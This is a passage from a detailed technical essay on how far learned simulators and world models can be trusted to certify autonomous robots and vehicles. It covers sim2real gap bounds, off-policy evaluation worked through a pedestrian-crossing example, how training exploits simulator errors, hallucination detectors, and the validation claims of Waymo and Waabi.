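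The proof also needs the bound to hold for a whole run, but the theorem covers only single steps, and the controllers had up to 200 steps to reach the goal. If each step independently has a 0.5% chance of a gap above Λ, the chance that all 200 stay within the bound is 0.995^200, or about 37%. A gap above Λ doesn't necessarily cause a crash, but the proof no longer applies to that run. To cover all 200 steps with 99% probability without assuming independence, the tolerated chance of a larger gap at each step would have to be 0.005%, which takes about 60,000 real transitions.

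The random disturbance is a further weakness, because a real robot may err in the same direction every time. If it drifts 1 cm to the left at each step, it will be 2 m off course after 200 steps, whereas random errors of 1 cm to either side would typically add up to only about 14 cm. Using the worst possible disturbance at every step would fix this, but fewer controllers would pass. In their abstract, Akella and colleagues promise an arbitrarily high probability of safe behaviour on hardware, which a one-step bound cannot guarantee. Later they write only that good controllers "should likely" do well on hardware, and the evidence supports this weaker claim.

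### Letting the gap vary with state and command

A single number is also needlessly conservative. A model of a car may be accurate on a straight road and poor in a skid, but Λ would apply the skid's error everywhere. *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2024) replaces Λ with a simulation-gap function, which gives a separate bound for each state and command.

They try every allowed command at each state on a grid fine enough that every possible state lies close to a tested one. They then fit a function that lies above all the observed gaps. To cover the states between grid points, they add an allowance equal to the distance to the nearest tested state times a Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the gap and the fitted function can change. If the constant is right, the bound holds for every state, not just 99% of them.

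In their pendulum experiment, the researchers designed one controller from the plain equations and another that allowed for the gap. Both had to keep the pendulum within a set range of angles. In PyBullet, a detailed physics simulator, only the second did. However, it could guarantee this from fewer starting positions, as is usual when a controller allows for errors.

The claim of complete coverage depends on a Lipschitz constant estimated from finite data. The estimate could be badly wrong if the gap jumps, as it might when a foot touches the ground. The grid also needs many points. Even for the pendulum, whose state is just two numbers, an angle and a speed, the finest spacing in the paper takes roughly a million combinations of state and command. Each further number in the state multiplies the total, so nobody could cover the possible images from a car's camera this way.

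*Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) uses a neural network for the gap function, so its shape doesn't have to be guessed in advance. The method still needs data from a grid of test points. For a wheeled robot with two position coordinates and two speed commands, collecting the data and solving the optimisation problem took about a day and a half. In one coordinate, the optimisation gave a bound of 0.11 on the fitted gap, and the allowance for untested points added more than 0.17, which is most of the final bound.

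Both papers use a second simulator in place of reality, on the assumption that it is close to the physical world. The experiments show that the method can bound the gap between two simulators. Someone would have to repeat the grid on hardware to draw conclusions about a physical machine.

### Comparing whole runs

Measuring the gap over a complete run avoids the problem of errors building up from step to step. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022) does this with a safety score that is positive when a run meets its requirement and increases with the robot's margin. If the worst average score over all test conditions is 0.5 in simulation, and the real and simulated scores never differ by more than 0.2 on average, then the worst real average is at least 0.3. The paper searches for the worst conditions with Bayesian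 optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next test.

This bound applies to average scores, so a robot with a good average may still fall over in some runs. It also applies to only one controller. A different walking gait would produce different runs, so the tester would have to measure the gap on hardware again. One-step gaps don't need to be remeasured for each controller, but testers can infer much less from them about a whole run.

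*Deterministic World Model for Closed-loop Verification of End-to-End Vision-based Controller* (Geng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also compares whole runs, and uses a learned model in a formal proof. Its controllers steer using camera images. The equations of motion are known, but no equation gives the image the camera will record in each state, so the researchers trained a neural network to generate it.

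The proof starts from a small range of states, such as every pole angle between 5 and 6 degrees, and calculates a set that contains all the images the network could generate for that range. From those images it calculates every action the controller could take, and from those actions every state the system could reach next. If the final set of states lies inside the goal after 10 or 20 such steps, every run from that range succeeds in the model. Earlier work used image generators with a random input that had no physical meaning. The verifier therefore had to allow for images that no camera would produce, and the sets grew too large to be useful. Geng and colleagues removed the random input. They also trained the network to generate images that lead the controller to the same action as the real ones, because a slightly misplaced object can change the action a great deal.

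So far the proof covers only the model. To extend it to the real system, the researchers start both from the same states, record the largest distance between them during each run, and sort these distances from smallest to largest. With *k* runs, they take the distance in position (*k* + 1) × 0.95, rounded up, and enlarge the final set by that amount. This technique, conformal prediction, guarantees that a new run will stay within that distance with at least 95% probability, provided it comes from the same distribution as the recorded runs. It needs at least 19 runs. Akella and colleagues' formula would require 59 for 95% coverage, because it also gives 95% confidence in the particular bound obtained. The conformal guarantee is instead an average over the sets of runs the tester might have recorded.

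The researchers divided the starting states into small cells and checked each cell with 100 runs of the "real" system. The verifier never certified a cell that failed this check. The share of good cells that it could certify depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Good cells certified in the model alone | Good cells certified after enlarging the set |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 85% | 13% |
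| Driving a weak car up a hill | 96% | 94% |
| Controlling a pendulum | 93% | 65% |
| Braking behind another car | 97% | 97% |

Small errors grow quickly when a pole is balancing on a cart, so the allowance has to be large and 87% of good cells fail to qualify. Geng and colleagues call this "the price of rigor". It's better for a verifier to refuse good cells than to accept bad ones, but one that refuses this many is of little use to a developer.

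The 95% guarantee is also weaker than it may seem. The researchers use one distance per task, and the guarantee applies to a start drawn at random from the whole range. For the pole, that range has 3,600 cells. The 5% of runs that exceed the distance could all begin in the same 180 cells, some of which the verifier might have certified. A guarantee for each cell would require separate runs from each. The researchers also enlarge only the final set, so the guarantee covers where the system ends up but not what happens on the way.

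Three of the four tasks come from OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated control problems, so the "real" camera in those tasks is also simulated. The network is small, with three ordinary layers and three that enlarge the image, yet the braking proof took 13.5 hours on 64 processor cores to cover ten steps. Geng and colleagues say their network struggles with cluttered backgrounds, several moving objects or large changes in lighting, conditions found on most streets.

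Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, address part of this by restoring variation in a physically meaningful form. Their network takes inputs for conditions such as lighting, each with a stated range, and the proof covers every combination within those ranges. The ranges amount to an operating envelope that a board could read. On a braking task with colour images, which nobody had verified before, their procedure either proved safety or found a failure for more than 80% of the starting states. They trained the network on simulated images, and they accept that the proof applies to a real car only to the extent that the network is faithful.

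In both papers, the network generates only the camera image, and known equations determine the motion. A generative driving simulator like Waymo's must also predict what other road users will do. A proof about such a simulator would need to bound those predictions too, and the simulator's network is far too large for today's verifiers.

### What carries over to a learned simulator

The sampling methods don't have this difficulty with size. Akella and colleagues' theorem uses only the simulator's outputs, so 299 comparisons give the same guarantee whether the simulator is based on Newton's laws or is a video generator with billions of weights. Conformal prediction doesn't depend on the simulator's contents either. The board should instead examine three assumptions about how the tester makes the comparisons.

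**A meaningful distance.** For a robot, the distance between two outputs is easy to define but still needs care. The figure of 0.198 for the Robotarium has no natural unit, because the robot's state combines a position in metres with a heading in radians. A meaningful distance is much harder to define for images, since removing a faraway pedestrian changes fewer pixels than darkening the sky a little. A tester can compare the positions and speeds of objects instead of pixels, but must then extract them from the images, which adds errors. With software agents, a reply that a booking is cancelled differs by one word from a reply that it isn't. The tester could score each reply as right (0) or wrong (1), but a single wrong reply in the sample would then make the largest error 1, and a bound of 1 rules out nothing. SimVerity, which presents a method for checking smart-home agents, argues that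 the traces of such agents don't fit conformance theory.

The 99% applies to inputs drawn by the tester's own sampling procedure. Akella and colleagues drew commands uniformly at random, but a controller doesn't choose its commands that way. One that takes every corner at full speed could spend most of its time in the worst 1% of cases. A tester can instead sample the states and commands that a particular controller produces, but then can't reuse the measurements for other controllers. The samples must also be independent. Akella and colleagues held each random command for 50 time steps on the Robotarium so that the next sample would start from an unrelated state. The 300 frames in a ten-second clip at 30 frames per second aren't independent samples, because they all record the same event.

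The bound applies only to one version of the simulator and one version of the real system. Worn tyres or a new braking unit change the real system, while retraining or an outside supplier's update changes the simulator. After any of these changes, the tester has to start again with new samples. For a laboratory robot, that takes an afternoon. For a driving simulator, the real system includes other drivers, whose behaviour may change once they get used to robotaxis.

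The methods also require the freedom to choose what the real system does, which field logs can't provide. Akella and colleagues could send a robot to any point in the arena and give it any command within its limits. In logs, the logging policy has already made those choices. A company can set aside 299 independent transitions from its logs, compare them with the simulator's predictions and obtain a valid bound, but only for actions chosen the way the logged drivers chose them. The bound may not hold for an agent that acts differently. The company can try some of the missing actions, such as hard braking on ice, on a test track. But it can't try random steering commands on a motorway, so it can't collect the real transitions that the theorem requires for many of the cases that most worry a safety board.

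## A worked example: when the agent does what the logs do not show

A company that can't experiment on public roads has to rely on what other drivers happened to do there. The following case is invented, so we know the true crash rate and can compare it with the simulator's.

The company's logs contain 100,000 approaches to a crossing with a pedestrian. In 99,900 of them, the pedestrian didn't wave and the human driver braked. In the other 100, the pedestrian waved the car through and the driver drove on. The logs don't record the waving. Nobody crashed in any of the approaches.

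The agent under test drives on in 30% of approaches, whether or not the pedestrian waves. When it drives on and the pedestrian hasn't waved, it crashes 20% of the time. Pedestrians don't wave in 99.9% of approaches, so on the road the agent would crash in 0.3 × 0.999 × 0.2, or about 6%, of approaches. The company trained its simulator on the logs, which contain no crashes, and the simulator predicts none. After 3,000 simulated runs without a crash, the rule of three would give the board an upper bound of 0.1% on the crash rate, a sixtieth of the true rate.

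The logs contain few examples of driving on, and all of them come from unusually safe occasions. Logging for longer would provide enough examples, but they would still be biased toward safe occasions.

### Reweighting the logs

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how one policy would perform from records of what another policy did. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) argues that testing an agent in a generative world model is a form of off-policy evaluation. The model learned from actions chosen by the policy that produced the logs, but during the test it must predict the results of actions the agent chooses.

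A standard method needs no simulator. It gives each logged case an importance weight, which is the probability that the agent would take the logged action divided by the probability that the human drivers would. The agent drives on 30% of the time and the human drivers did 0.1% of the time, so each of the 100 cases of driving on gets a weight of 0.3/0.001 = 300. Each case of braking gets 0.7/0.999, or about 0.7. The reweighted logs contain the equivalent of 30,000 cases of driving on and 70,000 of braking, which matches the agent's mix of actions. The estimated crash rate is still zero, because multiplying zero crashes by 300 gives zero.

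With weights this uneven, a few records determine most of the estimate. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

100,000² / (100 × 300² + 99,900 × 0.7²) ≈ 1,100.

For a typical outcome, the 100,000 logged approaches are about as informative as 1,100 approaches driven by the agent itself. They are less informative about crashes, because only 100 of them show what happens after driving on. Taken at face value, 100 cases without a crash bound the risk of driving on at about 3%. The agent drives on in 30% of approaches, so its crash rate could be as high as 0.9%. Applying the rule of three to the effective sample of 1,100 would have given a bound of 0.27%.

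The method can't be used at all for actions that no logged driver took. Suppose all 100 drivers crept past at 10 km/h and the agent drives past at 50 km/h. The logging probability is then zero and the weight is undefined. A simulator will still produce an answer by extending patterns from cases its network treats as similar. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) introduced the term extrapolation error for the mistakes that arise when a policy picks actions unlike those in the data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an agent learning by trial can correct such a mistake by taking the action, but one learning from fixed logs can't. A tester who has only logs can't correct the simulator's mistakes this way either.

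A simulator also trained on other data may extrapolate well. For example, one trained on millions of street videos might have learned what happens when a car doesn't stop for someone on a crossing. But the company can't confirm this from its own logs.

### Why more logs of the same kind don't help

The true crash rate of 6% is far above the 0.9% bound because the 100 cases only show what happens when a car drives on *after a wave*. They are a fair sample of that, and the bound is correct for it. If the company collected ten million approaches instead, it would have 10,000 crash-free cases of driving on and would put the agent's crash rate below 0.009%. The board would be more confident, but the true rate would still be 6%.

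The error doesn't depend on large weights either. An agent could drive on in 0.1% of approaches, as often as the human drivers, but choose them at random. All its weights would be 1, so the logs would appear to cover it perfectly, but it would still crash about once in 5,000 approaches.

*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying distinction as one between observational and interventional prediction. An observational model predicts what usually followed when drivers drove on, which in the logs is no crash. A test needs a prediction of what would follow if we made this car drive on, which is a crash about 20% of the time. The two predictions differ because a hidden cause, here the wave, influenced both the drivers' choice and the outcome.

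No training method can solve this problem using the logs alone. In *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, Yu (2026) proves that two environments can generate exactly the same logs and still respond differently when someone sets the action from outside. This can happen when the logging policy never took the action, or when the record omits something that affected both the action and the result. In the crossing example, there could be a second town where pedestrians always wait and driving on is always safe. If drivers there behave the same way, its logs would be identical to the company's, so any program that reads only the logs must give the same answer for both towns.

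Recording the wave would show the company that drivers never drove on in the 99,900 approaches without one. The company still wouldn't know how risky it is to drive on without a wave, but it would know that its logs don't cover that case. A simulator trained on raw video might find the raised hand without anyone labelling it, but one trained on extracted positions and speeds could not. Software logs have similar omissions. A support worker may approve refunds only after a phone call that the ticket doesn't mention, and an agent that copies the refunds will approve them without the call.

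If the company can't record the cause, it can ask how much a hidden cause might matter. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method for this called sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst assumes a limit on the influence of unrecorded factors and gets a range of results instead of a single number. With no limit, the agent's crash rate could be anywhere from 0 to 30%, because nobody knows what would have happened if the 99,900 drivers who braked had driven on. If the board assumes that driving on in those approaches is at most ten times as risky as the 3% bound for the logged cases, the crash rate is at most 0.3 × 30% = 9%, and the true rate is within that range. If it assumes a factor of five, the result is at most 4.5%, which is below the true rate. Nobody can tell from the logs which factor is right, so someone who knows about pedestrians has to choose it.

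Logs can mislead even when they contain every action in every situation many times. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) constructs a case in which the logging policy acts on what happened earlier in the run, and its behaviour keeps removing the evidence that a tester needs about the new policy. The number of logged runs needed to estimate the new policy's average score to within 1/8 grows by half with every extra step, so 50 more steps multiply it by over 600 million. Jajoo designed the case to be difficult, and real logs may be much easier to work with. But human drivers also act on what happened earlier, so a count of how often each action appears in each situation can't prove that logs are adequate.

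### How small errors add up over a run

A real drive involves thousands of decisions, rather than the single one at the crossing. *Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026) gives a bound on the total effect of a simulator's errors that holds even if what happens next depends on everything that came before.

Let ε(*h*, *a*) be the simulator's error for one step. It is the largest difference between the real and simulated probabilities of any event, given the history *h* and the action *a*. Now imagine a real run and a simulated run side by side, sharing their random draws as far as possible. At each step they continue identically except with probability ε(*h*, *a*). While they are identical, the agent has the same information in both and chooses the same actions. Their verdicts can therefore differ only if the runs split at some step. The chance of a split somewhere in *H* steps is at most the sum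 of the chances at each step, so

|P(real failure) − P(simulated failure)| ≤ *H* × average one-step error *under the agent's own behaviour*.

The company can't measure that average, because the agent has not yet driven on the road. At best it can measure the error on the logs. Let *C* be the largest ratio between how often the agent produces a combination of history and action and how often the logs contain it. No error can then count more than *C* times as heavily for the agent as it does in the logs, which gives

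|P(real failure) − P(simulated failure)| ≤ *H* × *C* × average one-step error *on the logs*.

Suppose a run has 100 steps and the simulator's average error on the logs is 0.001. If the agent behaves exactly as the logged drivers did, *C* is 1 and the two failure rates differ by at most 10 percentage points. If *C* is 10, the limit is 100 points, which any two failure rates satisfy. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) proves a closely related bound on the performance of a controller designed in a learned model, and constructs examples in which the bound holds with equality, so a better proof alone cannot remove the factor *C*.

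At the crossing, *C* is 300. A simulator that predicts braking perfectly but gets all 100 cases of driving on completely wrong has an average log error of only 0.001. The agent drives on in 30% of approaches, so its simulated crash rate could be wrong by 30 percentage points, which equals 1 × 300 × 0.001.

The hidden wave causes a worse problem. The simulator's predictions match the logs perfectly, so its measured error is zero and the bound appears to be zero too. But ε is the error when someone *sets* the action, and the logs show only what happened when drivers chose it. The second formula is therefore valid only if the recorded history includes everything that influenced both the drivers' choices and the outcomes. If the history includes the wave, the logs contain no cases of driving on without one, so *C* is infinite.

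Even without hidden causes, *C* can be enormous. If the agent is just 10% more likely than the logging policy to take each of 100 actions in a row, it is almost 14,000 times as likely to produce the whole sequence. Developers can avoid this multiplication if a short description of the present state, such as everyone's position and speed, contains everything that matters for the future. They can then compare how often each state occurs under the agent and under the logging policy, as Ross and Bagnell do.

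The error on the logs is also hard to measure, because each situation in the logs has one outcome and ε compares whole distributions of outcomes. Ahmed and Khalil do not estimate it, so their bound gives no numerical guarantee for their own simulator. They use the bound to decide which data to collect. In their experiment, the language model GPT-6.1 Sol managed two workers in Cairo over chat to build as many desk lamps as possible on a fixed budget. Ahmed and Khalil then built the simulator from the transcripts, so that it would be most accurate about the shops and mistakes that this agent tends to meet. When they ran the agents without hints, 67% of the simulator's log entries that named a business named only businesses from the real attempt. The rest named at least one that nobody had dealt with, and none of their checks measures how realistic those are.

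The bound is deliberately pessimistic. Errors can cancel, and two runs that diverge may still end with the same verdict. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) improves the classic bound so that it grows less than proportionally with the error. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses a milder version of *C*, which compares the model's *errors* under the agent's behaviour with its errors on the logs. By that measure, the full factor of 300 wouldn't apply to a simulator that generalises well from 100 examples. But the company needs real outcomes of the agent's actions to show that the simulator generalises well.

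It also matters whether the claim concerns one agent or all of them. The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes a ratio for a single policy from one that holds for every policy, which requires logs that explore practically everything. A developer may be able to show that its logs cover one cautious agent, but will rarely be able to show that they cover whatever agent a customer brings next year.

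### How training and selection exploit the errors

So far the agent's habit of driving on has arisen by chance, but training the agent inside the simulator will tend to create such habits. Suppose the company trains it there, rewarding it for saving time and penalising crashes. In the simulator, driving on saves time and never causes a crash, so training pushes the share of approaches in which the agent drives on from 30% towards 100%. The real crash rate rises towards 20% while the simulated rate stays at zero. Ross and Bagnell describe this mechanism, in which a model can make rarely explored actions look much better than they are and the learned policy then favours those actions.

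Choosing among finished agents has the same effect, though weaker. If 50 versions all fail 5% of the time in reality, and a simulator's estimates scatter around 5% with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best-looking version will typically have an estimated failure rate of about 2.75%, even though the estimates are right on average. The difference is simulator error, so the company has to test the winner outside that simulator.

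*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) shows how large the effect can be. The released training data for a simulated four-legged robot contain 10,000 time steps of walking, with no falls. Singh trained simulators on these data, then trained walking policies in three of those simulators. At most 0.2% of the imagined episodes ended in a fall. When Singh ran the same policies in a conventional physics simulator, they fell in all 80 episodes. A policy from the original developers' simulator fell in only 10% of episodes there, yet it had earned lower scores in imagination than the policies that always fell. The failed policies had moved 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as the developers' own walking policy. The physics simulator was Singh's own and stood in for a real robot, but the policies failed too consistently in it for the result to be borderline.

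Accuracy on recorded walking did not predict which simulators were safe to train in. Singh made 18 copies of the developers' simulator, each with a small adjustment, and all 18 predicted one and eight steps ahead better than the original. But 13 of them produced policies that mostly failed to walk. Running a trusted walking policy inside each simulator gave a better ranking, although Singh cautions that this check may only measure how much a copy differed from the original.

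The simulator can also get the ranking of agents wrong, even though a ranking is the weakest claim a board might want. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the reverse is true in reality. The paper proves that such a pair exists whenever the set of policies includes all small variations of some policy, unless the model ranks every policy correctly or either the model or reality ranks them all equally. The theorem doesn't establish that the two agents before the board are such a pair, but training searches through a very large set of policies and rewards any that the simulator overrates.

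A policy trained in a flawed simulator can still do well in the real environment. In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026), researchers trained a policy for a ten-hero battle game entirely in a learned model, and it won 70.2% of its real games on one side of the map. The model was well calibrated on its original data, but on the policy's own games it predicted 1.79 times as many tower falls as occurred. After the researchers retrained the model on such games, a policy trained in it won 9.2 percentage points more often. Errors of this size are tolerable in a game because losing about 30% of matches harms nobody.

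Testers can also deliberately exploit a simulator's errors to find them. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) suggests evaluating a simulator by checking whether a policy can exploit its visual artefacts or invented contacts, which can produce successes that no real robot would achieve. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) train an adversarial policy to find where the model is most wrong, then collect real data there. On continuous control tasks, this cut prediction error in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. The method requires a real system that can safely carry out the adversary's actions.

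### Refusing a verdict

If the simulator can't be accurate everywhere, it could at least withhold verdicts on unfamiliar cases. Oefinger and colleagues require this for a verdict to be valid. The developer declares an operating envelope, and the system detects anything outside it and withholds a verdict.

Refused runs cannot be counted as passes. If the simulator refused every run in which the agent drives past the pedestrian, 30% of runs would have no verdict. The board could say only that the agent fails in at most 30% of approaches plus the share in which the simulator shows it failing. If the company dropped the refused runs, its results would describe an agent that always brakes. Refusal is most useful when it affects few runs, or when the company can repeat those runs on a test track.

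Detecting when a simulator is outside its limits requires checking the agent's actions as well as the scene. Here the crossing, the pedestrian and the weather are familiar, and only the decision to drive on is rare. Oefinger and colleagues mention conformal prediction as one possible detector, but it requires new data to come from the same distribution as the data used to calibrate it, and a new agent breaks that condition by behaving differently. They acknowledge that no general methods yet exist for defining the limits and reliably detecting departures from them.

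Disagreement among several models trained on the same logs can also serve as a detector, because each model fills gaps in the data differently. Singh found that disagreement among five predictors ranked errors well over 100 steps, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with actual error. But it greatly understated the size of the errors. Only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with the 68% expected if those deviations had been right. A tester could use disagreement to choose which simulated runs to repeat in reality, but not as an error bar in a safety case.

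At the crossing, the models might show no disagreement, because they would all learn from the same 100 safe cases and could all predict that driving on is safe.

### A large test of prediction and prevention

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, June 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on detection. Hansen and Wang use "hallucination" to mean a simulated future that looks plausible but departs from what the real environment would do. They argue that hallucination is mainly a problem of coverage.

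They assembled 427 hours of video, with the action recorded at every step, from 210 simulated tasks such as walking, moving objects and playing arcade games. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and kept ten for later. Because they also had the original simulators, they could check the model's predictions against the truth. They found failures in three parts of the process:

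- **Perception.** The network that compresses images redraws an unfamiliar scene as a familiar one. A new maze may come out with the walls of an old maze before the simulation has taken a single step.
- **Response to actions.** The predicted future hardly depends on the agent's action. Other researchers have measured this fault in driving models.
- **Longer runs.** The scene drifts into impossible events, such as a ball jumping back into play after a point in Pong.

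Hansen and Wang designed a detector for each failure, and none needs labels or extra training. One decodes a predicted image, encodes it again and measures the change. Another measures how much the prediction shifts during the last stages of computing it. The third repeats the prediction with different random numbers and measures the spread. Hansen and Wang divide each signal by the amount of motion in the scene, because scenes with a lot of motion would otherwise set off the detectors.

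On about 9,000 short clips that the model hadn't trained on, each detector's scores had a rank correlation of about 0.80 in magnitude with the actual quality of the prediction. Given one bad and one good clip chosen at random, the detectors scored the bad clip higher 87 to 89% of the time for ignored actions and 92 to 94% of the time for diverging scenes. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

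These are good results, but simpler measures come close. The amount of motion alone scores 80% for ignored actions and 93% for diverging scenes, where it beats one of the three detectors. Distance from the training data, a more direct measure of coverage, does worse than the detectors on both tests, at 81% and 73%. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that errors are predictable than that coverage explains them all.

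The researchers' first preventive measure was to change how often each task appeared in training. The 20 largest tasks had supplied 26% of the video frames and the 20 smallest only 0.7%. Giving every task equal weight made the model respond more strongly to actions and improved its longer predictions, without any new data.

They then collected 50 new runs for each of the ten unseen tasks, using different ways of choosing actions, and trained the model further on each set. To measure the benefit, they had a planner use the model to choose actions in the real task. Scores run from 0 to 1, and random actions score 0.118.

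| Additional data for the unseen tasks | Planner's score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| Agent does nothing | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen where a detector predicts errors | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 0.362 |
| Human players | 0.362 |
| All of these combined | 0.390 |

Data targeting the predicted errors produced more than half of the gain from expert or human data, without needing an expert. Data from random actions made the planner perform worse than adding no new data, so variety isn't enough if it misses the situations that matter for the task. Each score comes from only three attempts per task, so small differences may be chance.

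For a safety board, the main limitation is that the planner's score measures how useful the model is for choosing actions, not how often it would clear an agent that fails. Hansen and Wang also say their findings may not carry over to much larger models, or to real robots with noisy sensors and an incomplete view of their surroundings. Many of the recorded actions came from programmed policies with deliberate noise, so hidden causes like the wave probably had little influence on them. The detectors may therefore detect thin coverage well and still miss an error like the one at the crossing.

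### Trying the missing actions

The direct remedy for hidden causes is to choose some actions independently of the circumstances. If a coin decides whether the car brakes or drives on, the pedestrian's wave can no longer influence the choice, and a simulator trained on the results will learn the true risk. Very little such data may be needed. If driving on carries a 20% risk of a crash, 15 randomly chosen attempts would have a 96% chance of producing at least one crash, whereas the ten million logged approaches would have produced none. Yu proves, for a constructed family of environments, that no method using only logs can choose well in all of them, but that one informative experiment can settle the choice.

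Nobody would run this experiment with real pedestrians. The company could have a dummy cross on a test track, but then the result would depend on how well the dummy imitates pedestrians who haven't waved. The company would have to validate the dummy instead of the simulator, though people can at least inspect the assumptions behind the dummy's behavior.

A milder option is to vary actions a little around normal behaviour. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) tests this in simulated tasks where several agents must coordinate. The learned model evaluated unfamiliar policies more accurately when the recorded actions varied more, with errors falling by up to a factor of 100. But strong variation is dangerous on the road. A company could safely have its vehicles brake half a second later than usual on random occasions, but that data would be little help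 in predicting what happens when a vehicle does not brake at all.

Ross and Bagnell propose collecting half of each new batch of data with the current agent and half with a broad exploration policy. Anything the agent does is then at least half as common in the batch as in its own behaviour, so *C* is at most 2. They repeat the cycle after each change to the agent, and demonstrate it on a simulated helicopter. A driving company can do something similar with a safety driver on board. But if that driver brakes in time, the log doesn't show what the pedestrian would have done otherwise, so someone still has to estimate how many interventions prevented a crash.

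The company can also make the agent always brake at this crossing. The logs contain 99,900 approaches in which the driver braked, none of which ended in a crash, and this bounds the risk in approaches of that kind at about 0.003%. The remaining 0.1% of approaches, in which no logged driver braked, could add at most 0.1 percentage points, if every one ended in a crash. These bounds hold whatever made those drivers drive on, so the board wouldn't need to know about the waving.

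## Learned driving simulators: Waymo, Waabi, Vista and Epona

To address gaps in its logs, Waymo trains its simulator on far more than the logs. When it announced the Waymo World Model in February 2026, Waymo argued that most of the industry trains simulation models from scratch on a company's own road data, which limits them to what that company's cars have encountered. Waymo started with Genie 3, which had been trained on a broad range of video, then trained it further on driving scenes and taught it to generate lidar data. Lidar, the car's laser scanner, measures distance, which ordinary video does not record.

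Engineers can control a simulation by giving the car driving inputs or a new route. They can also edit the layout, for example by moving other road users or changing a traffic light. They can describe other changes in words, such as snow or nightfall. The system can turn an ordinary dashcam recording into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. A more efficient version runs longer scenes, where image quality is harder to keep stable.

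Broad pretraining probably helps most with how things look. For example, an engineer can test whether the car detects an elephant without a log of a Waymo car encountering one. Pretraining probably helps less with predicting what happens after the car acts, because ordinary video shows plenty of cars in snow but seldom comes with a record of how hard the driver braked. Waymo suggests using the model to test whether its car could have driven more confidently in a situation where it yielded. The answer depends on how other people would have responded to something the car didn't do, which is the same problem as with the pedestrian crossing.

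Waymo's announcement contains no validation figures. The company illustrates the system with video clips and describes its realism as good, but gives no comparison between simulated and real runs of the same software.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes how the company adapts a single large model to serve as the Driver, the Simulator and a Critic that grades driving. Waymo trains the Driver by trial and error inside the Simulator. When the Critic finds poor driving in the road logs, Waymo generates better alternatives, trains the Driver on them and tests the result in the Simulator, where the Critic checks that the fix worked. Waymo deploys the new Driver only if it also satisfies the company's safety framework.

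The Driver, Simulator and Critic come from the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots. If that model mistakes a line of cones for roadside clutter, the Driver may enter a closed lane and the Critic may not flag the error. Waymo's cars have a separate layer of software that checks each planned path, and the company accepts that "no amount of simulation" can replicate what the cars encounter when they drive themselves. But outsiders can't work out from either fact how often the simulator is wrong.

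### Waabi's matched runs

Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, has published a number. Its founder, Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, argues that a simulator is realistic if the vehicle drives in it as it would in the same situation on the road, whatever the images look like to a person. To measure this, Waabi records a real drive and builds a digital copy of the scene, including the other vehicles, the weather and the road surface. The copy supplies the opening moments of the simulation. The same release of the driving software then drives in a closed loop, typically for tens of seconds, and Waabi compares the simulated path with the real one:

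realism score = (1 − average relative distance between the paths) × 100.

Waabi's simulator, Waabi World, scored 99.7% overall. Urtasun shows five examples, all involving lane changes or merging traffic, with scores from 99.0% to 99.8%.

She makes a good case for matching individual runs instead of comparing overall statistics. A truck might brake hard equally often in the simulator and on the road, but for different reasons. In the simulator, its software might wrongly detect pedestrians in crowds, while on the road it might wrongly detect scraps of tyre. The totals would agree even though the simulator had reproduced none of the real events. Comparing matched runs would reveal this. It also tests everything between the scene and the wheels, including computing delays and gear changes.

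The score is hard to interpret because Urtasun doesn't say what the distance is relative to. If it is the distance driven, a truck that covers 600 m in 20 seconds could be 1.8 m off on average, half the width of a US lane, and still score 99.7%. An average can also hide rare but large mismatches. If 997 of 1,000 runs matched perfectly and the other three scored zero, the average would be 99.7%, but a safety board would mostly want to know about those three. Urtasun doesn't give the number of runs, and Waabi was scoring its own simulator. She calls the result "irrefutable evidence" of faithful simulation, which is too strong a claim to base on one average. Waabi could use the same pairs to report how often the simulated and real verdicts differed, which would be more useful to a board.

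Even then, the pairs would provide little evidence about unfamiliar actions, because each one starts from something the truck did. If the software behaves the same way in the simulator, the truck stays close to its recorded path, and the other drivers only have to repeat what they did in the recording. A high score is therefore weak evidence that Waabi World can predict how they would respond to a different manoeuvre. Waabi could check this by staging the same scene twice on a test track, with two versions of the software that behave differently, then building the digital copy from the first run and testing whether the simulator predicts the second.

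### An admissibility ladder

Urtasun believes matched runs can test any closed-loop simulator, even one that generates sensor data directly. Oefinger and colleagues are more pessimistic about fully generative simulators. In conventional testing, they argue, engineers use a simulator they trust to test a policy they don't yet trust. A generative simulator is itself unverified, so someone has to validate it before using it to validate the policy. They call this "trust inversion".

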